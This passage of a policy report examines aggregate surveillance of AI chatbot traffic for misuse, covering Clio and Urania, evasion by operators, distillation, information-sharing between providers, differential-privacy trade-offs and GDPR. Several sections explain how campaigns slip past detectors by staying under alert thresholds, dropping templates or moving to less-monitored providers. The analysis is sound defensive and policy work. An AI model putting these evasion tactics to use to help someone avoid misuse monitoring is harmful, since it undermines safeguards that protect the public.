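Aggregate surveillance can miss someone who needs only one good answer about making a nerve agent, because that person adds just one conversation to the total. A provider could raise an alert at the first such request, but that would do the same job as a monitor that checks conversations individually. Clio's developers concede that it can't find a lone example of extreme misuse, so providers still need to monitor every conversation for the most serious requests. Aggregate surveillance may also detect a dangerous campaign too late, because the first few answers may do all the harm before the campaign is large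 enough to notice.

Privacy rules also remove some small clusters. According to Tamkin and colleagues, Clio keeps a cluster only if it exceeds minimum numbers of both conversations and accounts. The French agency that filled about 70 fake news sites used a single account, so if its requests had formed their own cluster, Clio could have removed it. Anthropic applies different privacy rules when it runs the tool for safety work, so its safety staff may see clusters that its researchers don't.

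### Traffic that a provider cannot see

Some business customers have zero-retention agreements, under which the provider doesn't keep their prompts. Tamkin and colleagues excluded all business customers, including these, from their published study of how people use Claude. A provider can still count zero-retention requests, since a classifier can check each one and add it to a total before the system discards the text. But when staff define a new category, they can't recount earlier traffic, and they can't read the conversations behind an alert. OpenAI's planned automated checks, Private Safety Processing, would fill part of this gap.

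Developers also sell their models through other companies' cloud platforms. The cloud company has the customer's billing details and may have the only logs, so the developer may be unable to compare those accounts with its own. OpenRouter can see when one customer uses several companies' models, but only in traffic that goes through it.

When an operator uses several providers, each provider sees only part of the campaign. The covert platform for life scientists, for example, offered models from several companies.

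Public health surveillance has gaps too. New York's diarrhoea scan covered about 75% of emergency visits and missed an outbreak among schoolchildren who went to a hospital outside the system. But the children didn't choose that hospital to avoid detection. When gaps in coverage are unrelated to the disease, epidemiologists can estimate how many cases they are missing. If hospitals that see 75% of visits record 75 cases, there are probably about 100 in all.

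That estimate fails when surveillance affects which provider people choose. Suppose a provider handles half of all model use and 20 misuse campaigns run each month. If the people running them choose a provider the way everyone else does, about ten campaigns use this one. If eight of those ten then move to a service that monitors less, the provider's alerts fall by 80% but total misuse stays the same. The provider can't tell from its own data whether misuse has stopped or moved elsewhere.

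### Open-weight models

Anybody can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers. Aggregate surveillance would miss misuse of a model run privately in this way, because there is no provider with traffic to count. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) adds that a developer's classifiers don't constrain such a model, and that users can cheaply undo its training to refuse harmful requests.

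These models are now close to the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. According to Just Security, the UK's AI Security Institute found that the gap in hacking ability had narrowed from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months in mid-2026.

How far open models lag depends partly on the test. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of 4–6 months on public benchmarks but 8–10 months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance. Even a ten-month gap gives only temporary protection. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 test in which GLM 5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update.

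Surveillance of closed models is therefore most useful against misuse that needs the newest abilities, during the months before open models catch up. It can still find less demanding campaigns, because their operators don't always switch to open models. The Bangladeshi operator used Claude to write headlines, which a much older model could have done. The largest open-weight models need expensive servers, so many people use them through a hosting company, which could monitor its traffic. But published cases come from people who stayed on a monitored service, so these cases can't show how many others run a model on their own computers.

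A missed distillation campaign can also enlarge this blind spot. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), the director of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, told a congressional subcommittee that distillation copies a model's abilities but not its safeguards. Just Security reports that a White House official has said the Chinese laboratory Moonshot distilled Anthropic's Fable model while developing Kimi K3. If so, requests that Anthropic could have monitored helped produce a model that people can use unobserved.

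### People who change their methods

An operator whose accounts are shut down can work out what probably gave them away and try something else. Knowing the threshold that triggers an alert would also help them avoid detection. A virus can escape detection too, if a mutation alters the part of its genome that a laboratory test looks for, but this happens by chance.

A detector's catch rate can fall even if no operator learns anything, because bans leave behind the campaigns that the detector is less likely to catch. Suppose 100 campaigns are running, and a detector catches 95% of the 80 that reuse a template and 20% of the 20 that don't, or 80 in total. If the remaining 20 carry on and no new ones start, four of them use a template and 16 don't. Next month the same detector will catch about seven of the 20, or 35%. A test on last month's campaigns would still show a catch rate of 80%.

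Payment fraud is an example of people moving to avoid a defence. When banks put chips in payment cards, copying a card for use in shops became much harder, and fraud shifted towards online purchases, which don't use the chip. A bank that monitored only shop payments would have mistaken this shift for a drop in fraud.

Anthropic doesn't publish its cluster settings because secrecy about the detector slows efforts to evade it. That secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking how small a campaign the system could find.

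### What hiding costs

Defenders of this kind of surveillance reply that evading it limits what an operator can do. To stay below a threshold, the operator has to send less or take longer, and to avoid a match, they have to give up text, accounts or software that already work. A detector that catches nobody could therefore still be useful if it forces every campaign to stay small.

The best support comes from social networks. In *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks*, Cao, Yang and colleagues (2014) describe a system that groups accounts doing similar things at about the same time. At Facebook and Instagram, it found more than two million malicious accounts and 1,156 large campaigns within a month. They argue that the people running these accounts can't easily avoid making them act at similar times, because they run many accounts from limited equipment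 and have to deliver results to customers on time.

Beutel, Xu and colleagues (2013) developed *CopyCatch*, which looks for groups of Facebook accounts that "like" the same pages at around the same time. They showed mathematically that avoiding this pattern severely limits how many likes an operator can produce. Because the result only covers what is possible under one detection rule, it doesn't show how many operators gave up.

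Some model misuse, like buying likes, is worthwhile only in bulk, but some takes just a few conversations. In the cluster that averages 2,000 conversations a day, a campaign could add 134 a day before the average count reached the limit. At that rate, a project that needs 10,000 conversations would take about 75 days, while one that needs 15 could finish on the first morning. Staying under the limit would therefore slow distillation and spam, but would hardly slow someone who wants a few dangerous answers.

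Even for distillation, the published figures don't show that detection has made the practice too expensive. Anthropic's count for Alibaba alone between May and July 2026 was about nine times the total it reported for three laboratories in February. Replacing banned accounts was evidently cheap enough to continue. The total might have been higher without the bans, but nobody can observe that.

### What providers share with one another

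Providers could close some of the gaps by sharing information. In one small example, a tip from OpenAI led Anthropic to the Kenyan tweets. The main formal channel is the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They signed a voluntary information-sharing agreement in March 2025. According to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), it covers weaknesses in models, threats to them, and abilities that could cause large-scale harm. The shared information can include prompts that get around safety rules, likely attackers and technical signs of an attack, and members may use it to improve their monitoring.

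In February 2026, the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and information about vulnerabilities. Two months later, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported that three members were also using the Forum to detect distillation.

Government channels deal mostly with vulnerabilities and incidents. Meserole told Congress that many developers have voluntary arrangements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body. In July 2026 the White House announced a group in which AI developers and essential services would share information about software vulnerabilities (Claims Journal, *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says*, 2026). In October a White House task force told laboratories to report incidents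 (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). The federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, has no visible part in the task force, and experts said this could hamper its work with operators of critical infrastructure (Geller, *As the White House touts its AI task force*, 2026).

### Indicators and counts

All of these channels exchange either indicators, which are details that help others recognise a known threat, or reports of particular problems. None of the published descriptions mentions counts of ordinary usage. For distillation, the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, has suggested sharing account details, network origins, patterns of behaviour and hashed prompts. A hash is a short code computed from a text, so two companies can check whether they received the same prompt without revealing it to each other. However, changing a single word in the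 prompt changes an ordinary hash.

Pooled counts could reveal a campaign that nobody has noticed, whereas indicators help a provider look for more of a campaign that somebody has already found. Suppose four providers each have a cluster that averages 20 conversations a day, and a campaign adds ten a day to each. Each provider sees about 30, which is below its alert threshold of 34. Together they see about 120 instead of the expected 80, which is above the combined threshold of 107.

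The providers wouldn't have to reveal their traffic to do this. Each could report only how many standard deviations its count was above its baseline, here about 2.24. For *n* independent scores, the combined score is

$$Z = \frac{z_1 + z_2 + \cdots + z_n}{\sqrt{n}} = \frac{4 \times 2.24}{\sqrt{4}} \approx 4.5$$

This matches the result from the pooled counts because the four baselines are equal. If they were unequal, the providers would have to weight the scores.

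The harder requirement is that providers define the category the same way. Each provider's clusters come from its own traffic, so one company's "delivery notifications" may be another's "customer messages". The scores also have to be independent. An election or exam season would raise the counts at all four companies together, and combining the scores would turn four mild rises into one strong false alarm. The Forum warns that sharing too broadly can burden members with "low-value noise".

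### Legal and competitive obstacles

AI companies would send their counts to rivals, or to a body their rivals belong to, whereas hospitals report to a health department that doesn't compete with them. Tamkin and colleagues note that providers have competitive reasons to withhold usage data, because the data could reveal information about their customers.

American antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors, adds to the reluctance. According to Just Security, Meserole testified that Forum members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation and had not discussed how to counter it. The obstacle is mostly uncertainty about what the law allows. Just Security thinks sharing some information about AI threats is presumably already legal, but companies' lawyers hesitate to approve it, particularly since 2024, when the government withdrew its general guidelines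 on collaboration.

In 2015, Congress passed a law that protects companies when they share information about ordinary cyber threats. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* that those protections now depend on a stopgap that lasts only until 11 December 2026.

A bill introduced in July 2026 would create a similar defence for AI security. Companies would have to prove they had acted in good faith and only to address a listed risk, and price-fixing and boycotts would stay illegal (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, 2026). Just Security argues for the bill, and its contributors advised the sponsors through an institute that supports the bill.

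Regulators have been suspicious of the companies' much bigger request for permission to coordinate a slowdown in AI development. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that the chair of the Federal Trade Commission doubted the companies' sincerity, and its *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the administration later called the request "moat-digging". Sharing warnings about fraudulent accounts restricts competition far less, but the bill covers both, so the dispute over slowdowns could delay the rest of the bill.

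Even if the bill passes, it may not protect the sharing of usage counts. The risks it lists include distillation by hostile states, weapons of mass destruction and serious threats to infrastructure, so it does not appear to cover ordinary spam and fraud. Providers would also need to share counts before they knew which categories contained misuse. They might struggle to prove that they had shared data showing a rise in delivery messages only to address a listed risk.

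## How much privacy must such surveillance cost?

Anthropic applies Clio's best-known privacy protections when it runs the tool for research. When it runs Clio to look for misuse, it turns off two of them, and authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts.

### Two sets of rules

Tamkin and colleagues describe four layers of privacy protection in Clio's research runs. Two are instructions to leave out private details, one for the model that summarises conversations and one for the model that names clusters. Before researchers see the results, Clio also discards any cluster with too few conversations or accounts, and a final model removes any cluster whose name or description still reveals something private.

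When Anthropic runs Clio for safety purposes, it skips the minimum cluster size and the final check. Anthropic says so less directly on its help page, which mentions "a different version of Clio" whose results staff can link to accounts. That version protects privacy mainly by limiting who can see the results.

The difference makes sense because a minimum size hides a campaign just when detecting it would be most useful. Suppose Clio samples a tenth of traffic and discards clusters with fewer than 50 conversations. A campaign has 10 conversations on its first day and doubles that number daily. It reaches a total of 310 on the fifth day and 630 on the sixth, of which Clio would sample about 31 and 63. Clio would therefore first keep the cluster on day six, even if every sampled conversation landed in it. A minimum of 30 accounts would have permanently hidden the Bengali fake news operation,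 which used 29.

The final check also removes clusters about a single company or politician, which may be just what an investigator needs. Tamkin and colleagues accept that their privacy measures may hide some important clusters for this reason.

So we can infer little about the privacy of safety runs from evidence that research runs protect privacy. That evidence still matters because providers publish research results and may one day share similar counts with one another.

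### Can a published cluster expose someone?

Tamkin and colleagues had a model rate the privacy of 5,000 conversations at each stage. About 10% of the raw conversations contained private information, compared with about 1.5% of the summaries and none of the final cluster descriptions.

In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) reached a much less reassuring result. They built a local copy of Clio and added 100 invented medical conversations to real ones from a public collection. An attacker who knew a patient's age, gender and one symptom then tried to learn the patient's illness from the published clusters. The attack succeeded with near-certainty for up to 65% of the patients.

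That figure comes from a copy of Clio running on Qwen, a Chinese model family that Clio's instructions weren't designed for. With Claude models, the attacker named the right illness for 34–39% of patients, compared with 22% for an attacker who guessed without seeing any clusters. A more cautious version of the attack gave an answer for only 17% of patients, but every answer was right.

Most of these tests used 1,000 real conversations, far fewer than Clio normally analyses. With 100,000 conversations and an attacker who knew five symptoms, the cautious attack worked on two of 100 patients and was right about both.

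The model that checks clusters for private information passed all 163 clusters that had revealed an illness, and rated more than half of them 5 out of 5 for privacy. It passed them because Clio's scale treats a description as acceptable if it narrows the subject down to a few thousand people, and a description of an elderly man with a kidney infection easily meets that standard. But someone who already knows the man and his symptoms can learn his diagnosis from that description.

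Mehta (2026), in *CanaryBench*, tested a cruder kind of leak. He planted recognisable strings, such as made-up email addresses, in 3,000 synthetic conversations and checked whether they turned up in cluster summaries. When the summaries quoted example conversations, strings leaked from 50 of the 52 clusters that contained them. Requiring at least 25 conversations per cluster and using software to delete anything resembling an identifier reduced the leaks to zero.

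The zero result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the software had a pattern for the planted strings and Clio paraphrases conversations instead of quoting them. The more useful result for surveillance is that the defences cut the number of published clusters from 54 to 32. The clusters lost were the smallest, where a new campaign would begin.

### The dispute over the 2026 audit

Annamalai and colleagues reported their attack to Anthropic. The company acknowledged the general risk but questioned how feasible the attack was, and said it was exploring better filtering and tighter access.

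Anthropic then published the results of its pilot with outside researchers, along with an audit by a privacy laboratory at Imperial College London. The auditors had two weeks, the published clusters and $1,000 of Claude credits. According to Anthropic, the auditors could not identify any user. They linked one cluster to a popular open-source project, because the cluster's description had kept distinctive phrases from the software. Anthropic plans to raise its minimum cluster sizes substantially in response.

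The attack depends on adding conversations to the data Clio analyses. Anthropic considers this possible but "far out of proportion to the reward". It publishes the dates of a sample only after the study, so an outsider wouldn't know when to act or what question the researchers were asking. The added conversations would also have to be selected by random sampling and pass human review.

Annamalai and colleagues object that outside researchers, or people they know, could have that information in advance. Anthropic considered a malicious researcher who tries to misuse a study's design, but not one who also adds conversations. Annamalai and colleagues also point out that Anthropic's threat report describes networks that send Claude millions of requests.

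The gap in the audit is real, but random sampling protects people more than the objection implies. Suppose 100 million conversations are eligible for a study and Anthropic samples 250,000. The victim's conversation then has a one in 400 chance of being in the data, and adding other conversations cannot change that. But sampling gives little protection to someone who has hundreds of conversations about the same illness.

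One of the three authors, Peter Kairouz of Google Research, also worked on Urania and SHIP, Google's alternatives to Clio. That is a reason to read the comparison with Urania carefully, but it doesn't cast doubt on the leaks, because anyone can check them against the known illnesses.

Neither side's evidence covers misuse detection. Anthropic's description of the risks it guards against explicitly excludes its own internal use of the tool, so the Imperial College audit provides no assurance about privacy in the safety runs.

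### What differential privacy guarantees

Clio's protections depend on models following instructions. Differential privacy instead adds random noise to results and limits mathematically how much they can reveal. Let $x$ and $x'$ be two sets of data that differ by one conversation, and let $M$ be the procedure that produces the published result. Liu and colleagues, who developed Urania, use the standard definition:

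$$\Pr[M(x) \in E] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(x') \in E] + \delta$$

The guarantee must hold for every possible set of results $E$. The parameter $\varepsilon$ limits how much including your conversation can change the probability of any result, and smaller values mean more privacy. The small number $\delta$ allows a slight chance that this limit fails. With $\delta$ at zero and $\varepsilon$ at 0.1, including your conversation can make any result at most 10.5% more likely. With $\varepsilon$ at 5, it could make a result up to 148 times as likely.

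Urania adds noise when it places the cluster centres, counts the conversations in each cluster and chooses keywords. A model then writes each description from the keywords alone, so it can't copy anything directly from the conversations.

Stronger privacy guarantees make such surveillance much less informative. Liu and colleagues compared Urania's topics with those from a simplified version of Clio. As they tightened the guarantee, the share of topics that Urania recovered fell from 72% to 8%, and the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300. Even the tightest setting had a total $\varepsilon$ of about 5. An early step removed only 11% of the summaries but 36% of the topic coverage, which suggests that the noise had eliminated particular kinds of conversation.

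When Annamalai and colleagues ran their attack on a version of Urania, the noise made the attacker's answers less reliable. With Claude models, 48% of the attacker's confident answers were right at an $\varepsilon$ of 25, compared with 100% for Clio. An $\varepsilon$ that large provides almost no formal privacy guarantee, and Annamalai and colleagues warn against relying on it.

Much stronger privacy guarantees are possible when the data are plentiful and the questions are broad. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) used Urania on 2.1 million Gemini conversations about making or editing images, with a total $\varepsilon$ of at most 0.04. But the study pooled 90 days of conversations into about 800 clusters and dropped any cluster with fewer than 50 conversations. That works for finding broad trends, such as people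 making images of themselves in football shirts, but detecting a fraud that lasts a week requires a faster method.

### What the noise does to an alert

The simplest private count adds noise from the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and long tails. If each user can change the count by at most one, the standard deviation of the noise is

$$\frac{\sqrt{2}}{\varepsilon}$$

or 14.1 when $\varepsilon$ is 0.1. The noise is the same size for every cluster, so it matters much more in a small one.

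Suppose a usage cluster averages 20 users a day with Poisson variation, and a campaign raises the count to 45. Without noise, the standard deviation is 4.5, so the rise is 5.6 standard deviations, enough for a clear alert. Adding noise with a variance of 200 raises the total variance from 20 to 220 and the standard deviation to 14.8, so the same rise is only 1.7 standard deviations. The table compares this with an equally surprising rise in a cluster that averages 2,000 users a day.

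| $\varepsilon$ | Standard deviation of noise | Rise from 20 to 45 | Rise from 2,000 to 2,250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 5.3 | 5.6 |
| 0.1 | 14.1 | 1.7 | 5.3 |
| 0.01 | 141 | 0.2 | 1.7 |

The long tails also make false alerts more common. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.1, an alert threshold of three standard deviations would produce about 30 false alerts a day across 5,000 small clusters, compared with the seven expected from a normal distribution.

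New categories suffer most. Chen and colleagues note that private methods for discovering categories can miss rare ones, because a category has to pass a threshold before the system may reveal that it exists. They use the threshold

$$\tau = 1 + \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(1-\delta)$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise (here from a bell curve) and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. If $\sigma$ is 14.1 and $\delta$ is one in 100,000, the threshold is about 61. A new kind of fraud with 25 conversations would usually stay invisible.

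### Daily releases and the privacy budget

An observer can learn little about anyone from one noisy count, but can average out the noise across many counts. If the same person's data go into several releases, the values of $\varepsilon$ add up, and the provider's limit on the total is called its privacy budget.

Someone who uses the model every day for a month contributes to 30 daily counts. If each count has a privacy loss of 0.1, the total is 3, and that person's data can change the odds of a result by a factor of up to 20, rather than 1.1. To keep the monthly total at 0.1, the provider would have to limit the privacy loss to about 0.0033 a day. The noise would then have a standard deviation of 424, which would hide even the rise from 2,000 to 2,250. More careful accounting can reduce these totals, but not enough to make small clusters detectable.

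A provider can avoid most of this by guaranteeing privacy for each conversation instead of each user. Each conversation belongs to one day and one cluster, so under this guarantee a month of daily counts causes no more privacy loss than one day's count. Urania and the Gemini study both use this weaker guarantee. Liu and colleagues leave protecting whole users and handling continuous streams of new data as open problems.

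Calculations on counts that are already noisy use no more of the privacy budget, so a provider can freely compute baselines and running totals from them. In the small cluster, 25 extra users a day would add up to 3.4 standard deviations after four days. Under the weaker promise, the campaign would therefore still trigger an alert, but on about the fourth day instead of the first.

Statisticians have also designed private alarms that reveal only when a change has occurred, without revealing the daily counts. *Sequential Change Detection with Differential Privacy* (Xie and Zhang, 2025) adapts the CUSUM by adding fresh Laplace noise to its running total of evidence each day and a single draw of noise to the threshold. The noise has scale $2\Delta/\varepsilon$, where $\Delta$ is the most that one altered entry can change the evidence.

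If $\varepsilon$ is at least $2\Delta$, the private version is eventually about as fast as the ordinary one. Below that, the bound on the delay grows in proportion to $2\Delta/\varepsilon$, so halving $\varepsilon$ doubles it. In the small cluster, one conversation changes the evidence by $\ln(45/20) \approx 0.81$. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.1 and one false alarm allowed every 1,000 days, the main term of the bound gives a delay of about ten days. That is longer than the four days from adding up the noisy counts, although the actual delay may be shorter than the bound.

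The method also requires knowing what the data look like before and after the change, which nobody knows for a new kind of misuse. *Privately detecting changes in unknown distributions* (2019) removes that requirement by comparing the ranks of old and new observations. *Locally private online change point detection* (2021) also adds noise before the analyst receives the data. But a chatbot company has to receive the original question so that its model can answer it.

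Differential privacy adds noise to protect people from whoever reads the results. The provider already holds the conversations, so adding noise to an alert that only its own investigators see would weaken detection and hide little from the company.

Adding noise makes more sense when counts leave the company, such as when several providers pool them. In the earlier example of four providers, the combined score was 4.5 standard deviations. Noise with an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 would reduce it to 1.3, too low for an alert. With an $\varepsilon$ of 1 it would still be 4.3, so pooling could still work with a moderate privacy guarantee.

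### How long do providers keep conversations?

When a company monitors for misuse internally, the main privacy losses come from how long it keeps conversations and who can read them. Under Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), people on its consumer plans can choose whether to let the company use their conversations to improve its models and safeguards. If they agree, it keeps their data for five years.

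Opting out of model training doesn't exempt a user's conversations from safety work. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* (2026) states that the company may analyse conversations flagged for safety review and train its safety models on them. A user flagged by mistake can therefore lose privacy even if the company doesn't ban the account.

Businesses could once avoid data retention by negotiating a zero-retention contract, though such contracts create gaps in surveillance. Avoiding retention has become harder for the most capable systems. In *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, Anthropic announced that from 9 June 2026 it would keep prompts and answers from these models for 30 days on every platform that offers them. The change affected customers with zero-retention arrangements, since Anthropic already kept consumer conversations for safety.

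By September, there was a compromise for some customers. TechRadar's *Fable enterprise user data won't be retained by Anthropic* describes Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which runs automated monitoring on a customer's own cloud. Anthropic doesn't keep the data, but some of it goes for analysis if there is "substantial evidence" of misuse. OpenAI has previewed something similar for its zero-retention customers. Such systems could protect one company's conversations well, but they make it harder to spot a campaign spread over many companies unless they also report counts.

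Thirty days is a reasonable retention period for outbreak detection. MUSES and New York's scan for diarrhoea both worked with about a month of data. A provider can delete the text after a month and keep the daily totals for years, and those totals would be enough for Farrington's regression. However, the provider couldn't recount or reread older conversations.

### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information about identifiable people, but not to truly anonymous data. This distinction roughly separates Clio's two uses. To judge whether its research releases are anonymous, Anthropic uses three tests from draft guidelines by the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates national regulators. The tests require that nobody can single out one person's record, link it to information held elsewhere, or infer something specific about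 an individual.

The third test is the hardest for a cluster map to pass. The map fails if an attacker can infer a known patient's illness from a cluster, even if the cluster's description names nobody.

Safety runs can't be anonymous in this sense, because staff can trace them to accounts. Replacing account names with codes doesn't make the runs anonymous as long as somebody holds the key. A provider therefore needs a lawful basis for the surveillance. The most likely basis is its legitimate interest in preventing abuse, which it must weigh against users' rights. Fraud prevention is one of the regulation's examples of such an interest, so a search for fraudulent accounts is fairly easy to defend.

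A search for unknown misuse is harder to justify because the regulation also requires a specific purpose and no more data than that purpose needs. Checking whether something unusual is happening is a vague purpose. The regulation has stricter rules for information about health, religion and political opinions, which people discuss with chatbots. It also restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect someone, which is another reason to have a person review a ban.

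### Why health departments may collect more

Health departments conduct surveillance under laws written for that purpose. American doctors must report certain diseases, and federal privacy rules let hospitals give patient data to public health authorities without asking each patient. In Europe, a separate provision of the GDPR allows health data to be processed to protect public health if a law sets out safeguards. An AI company that monitors usage relies instead on its terms of service and its own judgement of what counts as misuse.

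The purposes differ too. A patient whose record contributes to an alert may get treatment, or at least a warning, while an AI user whose conversation contributes to one may lose an account. People have less reason to accept surveillance when contributing to an alert can only hurt them, although they benefit if it stops someone else from defrauding them.

Health departments accept limits on what they see in return for their powers. They often receive records without names and have to ask the hospital who is ill. Several BioSense users complained about this.

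*Dynamically Adjusting Case Reporting Policy to Maximize Privacy and Utility* (2021) proposes using forecasts to adjust how much detail is released about cases as a pandemic develops, and finds that this protects privacy better than a fixed policy. The idea suits published usage data, where a category with thousands of users can safely be split more finely than one with 40. It doesn't help with early detection, because a misuse campaign is smallest at the start and would get the least detail then.

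### Monitoring that spreads to other purposes

A system that can find any pattern in conversations can find patterns unrelated to fraud or weapons. Before the 2024 election, Anthropic ran Clio on political conversations to look for breaches of published rules, and safety staff could trace the clusters to accounts. A company under pressure from a government could run the same search to find that government's critics.

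Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that someone could misuse a tool like Clio in ways that harm civil liberties. Their safeguards include access controls, limits on how long data is kept, and a decision not to support analysis by geography. The company set these policies itself and can change them. A court may also be able to demand whatever records the company keeps.

Commercial uses may spread faster than political ones. *Anthropic Debuts Tool for Your Boss to Spy on Your Claude Chats* (Wilkins, 2026) reports on a product that lets employers monitor how their staff use Claude. The product is separate from Anthropic's misuse investigations, and nothing suggests that employers receive results from them. But it shows how readily a company that can analyse conversations at scale finds other customers for the analysis.

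People may also change what they ask. Mehta warns that publishing narrow clusters could discourage users from seeking help with domestic violence, addiction or immigration problems. He doesn't measure this effect, which would be hard to do because a provider has no record of questions people decided not to ask.

### Is the surveillance justified?

Providers already run classifiers on individual conversations, so grouping those conversations doesn't necessarily expose more text to human readers, and may expose less. Without clusters, staff looking for the search-engine spammers would have had to read many marketing requests. Tamkin and colleagues add that reading conversations can distress reviewers.

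Grouping conversations creates information that no single conversation contains. It can show that 300 accounts are connected, or that a person belongs to a group. Activists who share a template for letters to their representatives look much like an influence operation, and a record linking their accounts could put them in danger if it leaked. A provider that checks each letter separately would not create that record.

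People who accept this surveillance and people who reject it often disagree about when privacy is lost. If privacy is lost as soon as software analyses a conversation without the user's agreement, no later safeguard can restore it, and the provider should keep and compare as little as possible. If it is lost mainly when someone can link a conversation to a particular person, most of the loss happens at a step the provider can control.

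The second view is more convincing for services that already screen every request, because comparing counts adds little further intrusion. But it does not justify unlimited access. The published evidence of Clio's benefits consists of three cases, with no dates or account totals. That is enough to support counting conversations, but not letting investigators browse accounts at will.

### Counting first, identifying later

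A provider could keep its counts sensitive to small campaigns while delaying the loss of privacy. Software would replace account names with random codes, then count conversations and link accounts without showing the conversations or accounts to staff. It would set no minimum cluster size, so it could detect new campaigns while they are still small. An alert would show staff only the category, the conversation count, the baseline and the number of accounts.

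Staff looking into a suspicious cluster of usage would first rule out logging errors and product launches as causes. They would then read a sample of summaries with identifying details removed, along with facts such as how many of the accounts were opened in the same week. If the cluster still looked suspicious, they would write down why and ask someone outside the team for permission to identify a random sample of the accounts. They would identify the rest only if the sample confirmed a campaign.

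The savings could be large. The hypothetical month at the start of this report had 116 alerts, of which 16 were real. Suppose each alert covers 300 accounts, the early checks dismiss 80 of the 100 false alerts, and staff identify 50 accounts for each alert that remains. This is how many accounts they would identify in total:

| | All accounts at the alert | In steps |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless clusters | 30,000 | 1,000 |
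| Campaign clusters | 4,800 | 4,800 |
| Total | 34,800 | 5,800 |

The example optimistically assumes that the early checks never dismiss a real campaign. Summaries of the spammers' keyword requests would have looked innocent, and only the pattern of accounts would have kept that case open.

Anthropic's published practice already includes part of this. Only a few people can trace a cluster to its accounts, and they review those accounts before acting. But Tamkin and colleagues don't say how much evidence a cluster needs before staff may look up its accounts, and they don't mention any outside approval. OpenAI's planned system is closer, since its staff would see only the category and severity of an alert.

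Each step takes time, and a fast fraud might finish before approval arrives. The provider could let software slow down the coded accounts in the meantime, without revealing whose they are. It could also allow immediate identification when a single request suggests a serious threat to life, provided someone reviews the decision within a day. When staff dismiss an alert, the provider should delete the links between the accounts it flagged, so 300 people who happened to ask for the same thing don't remain on a list of suspects.
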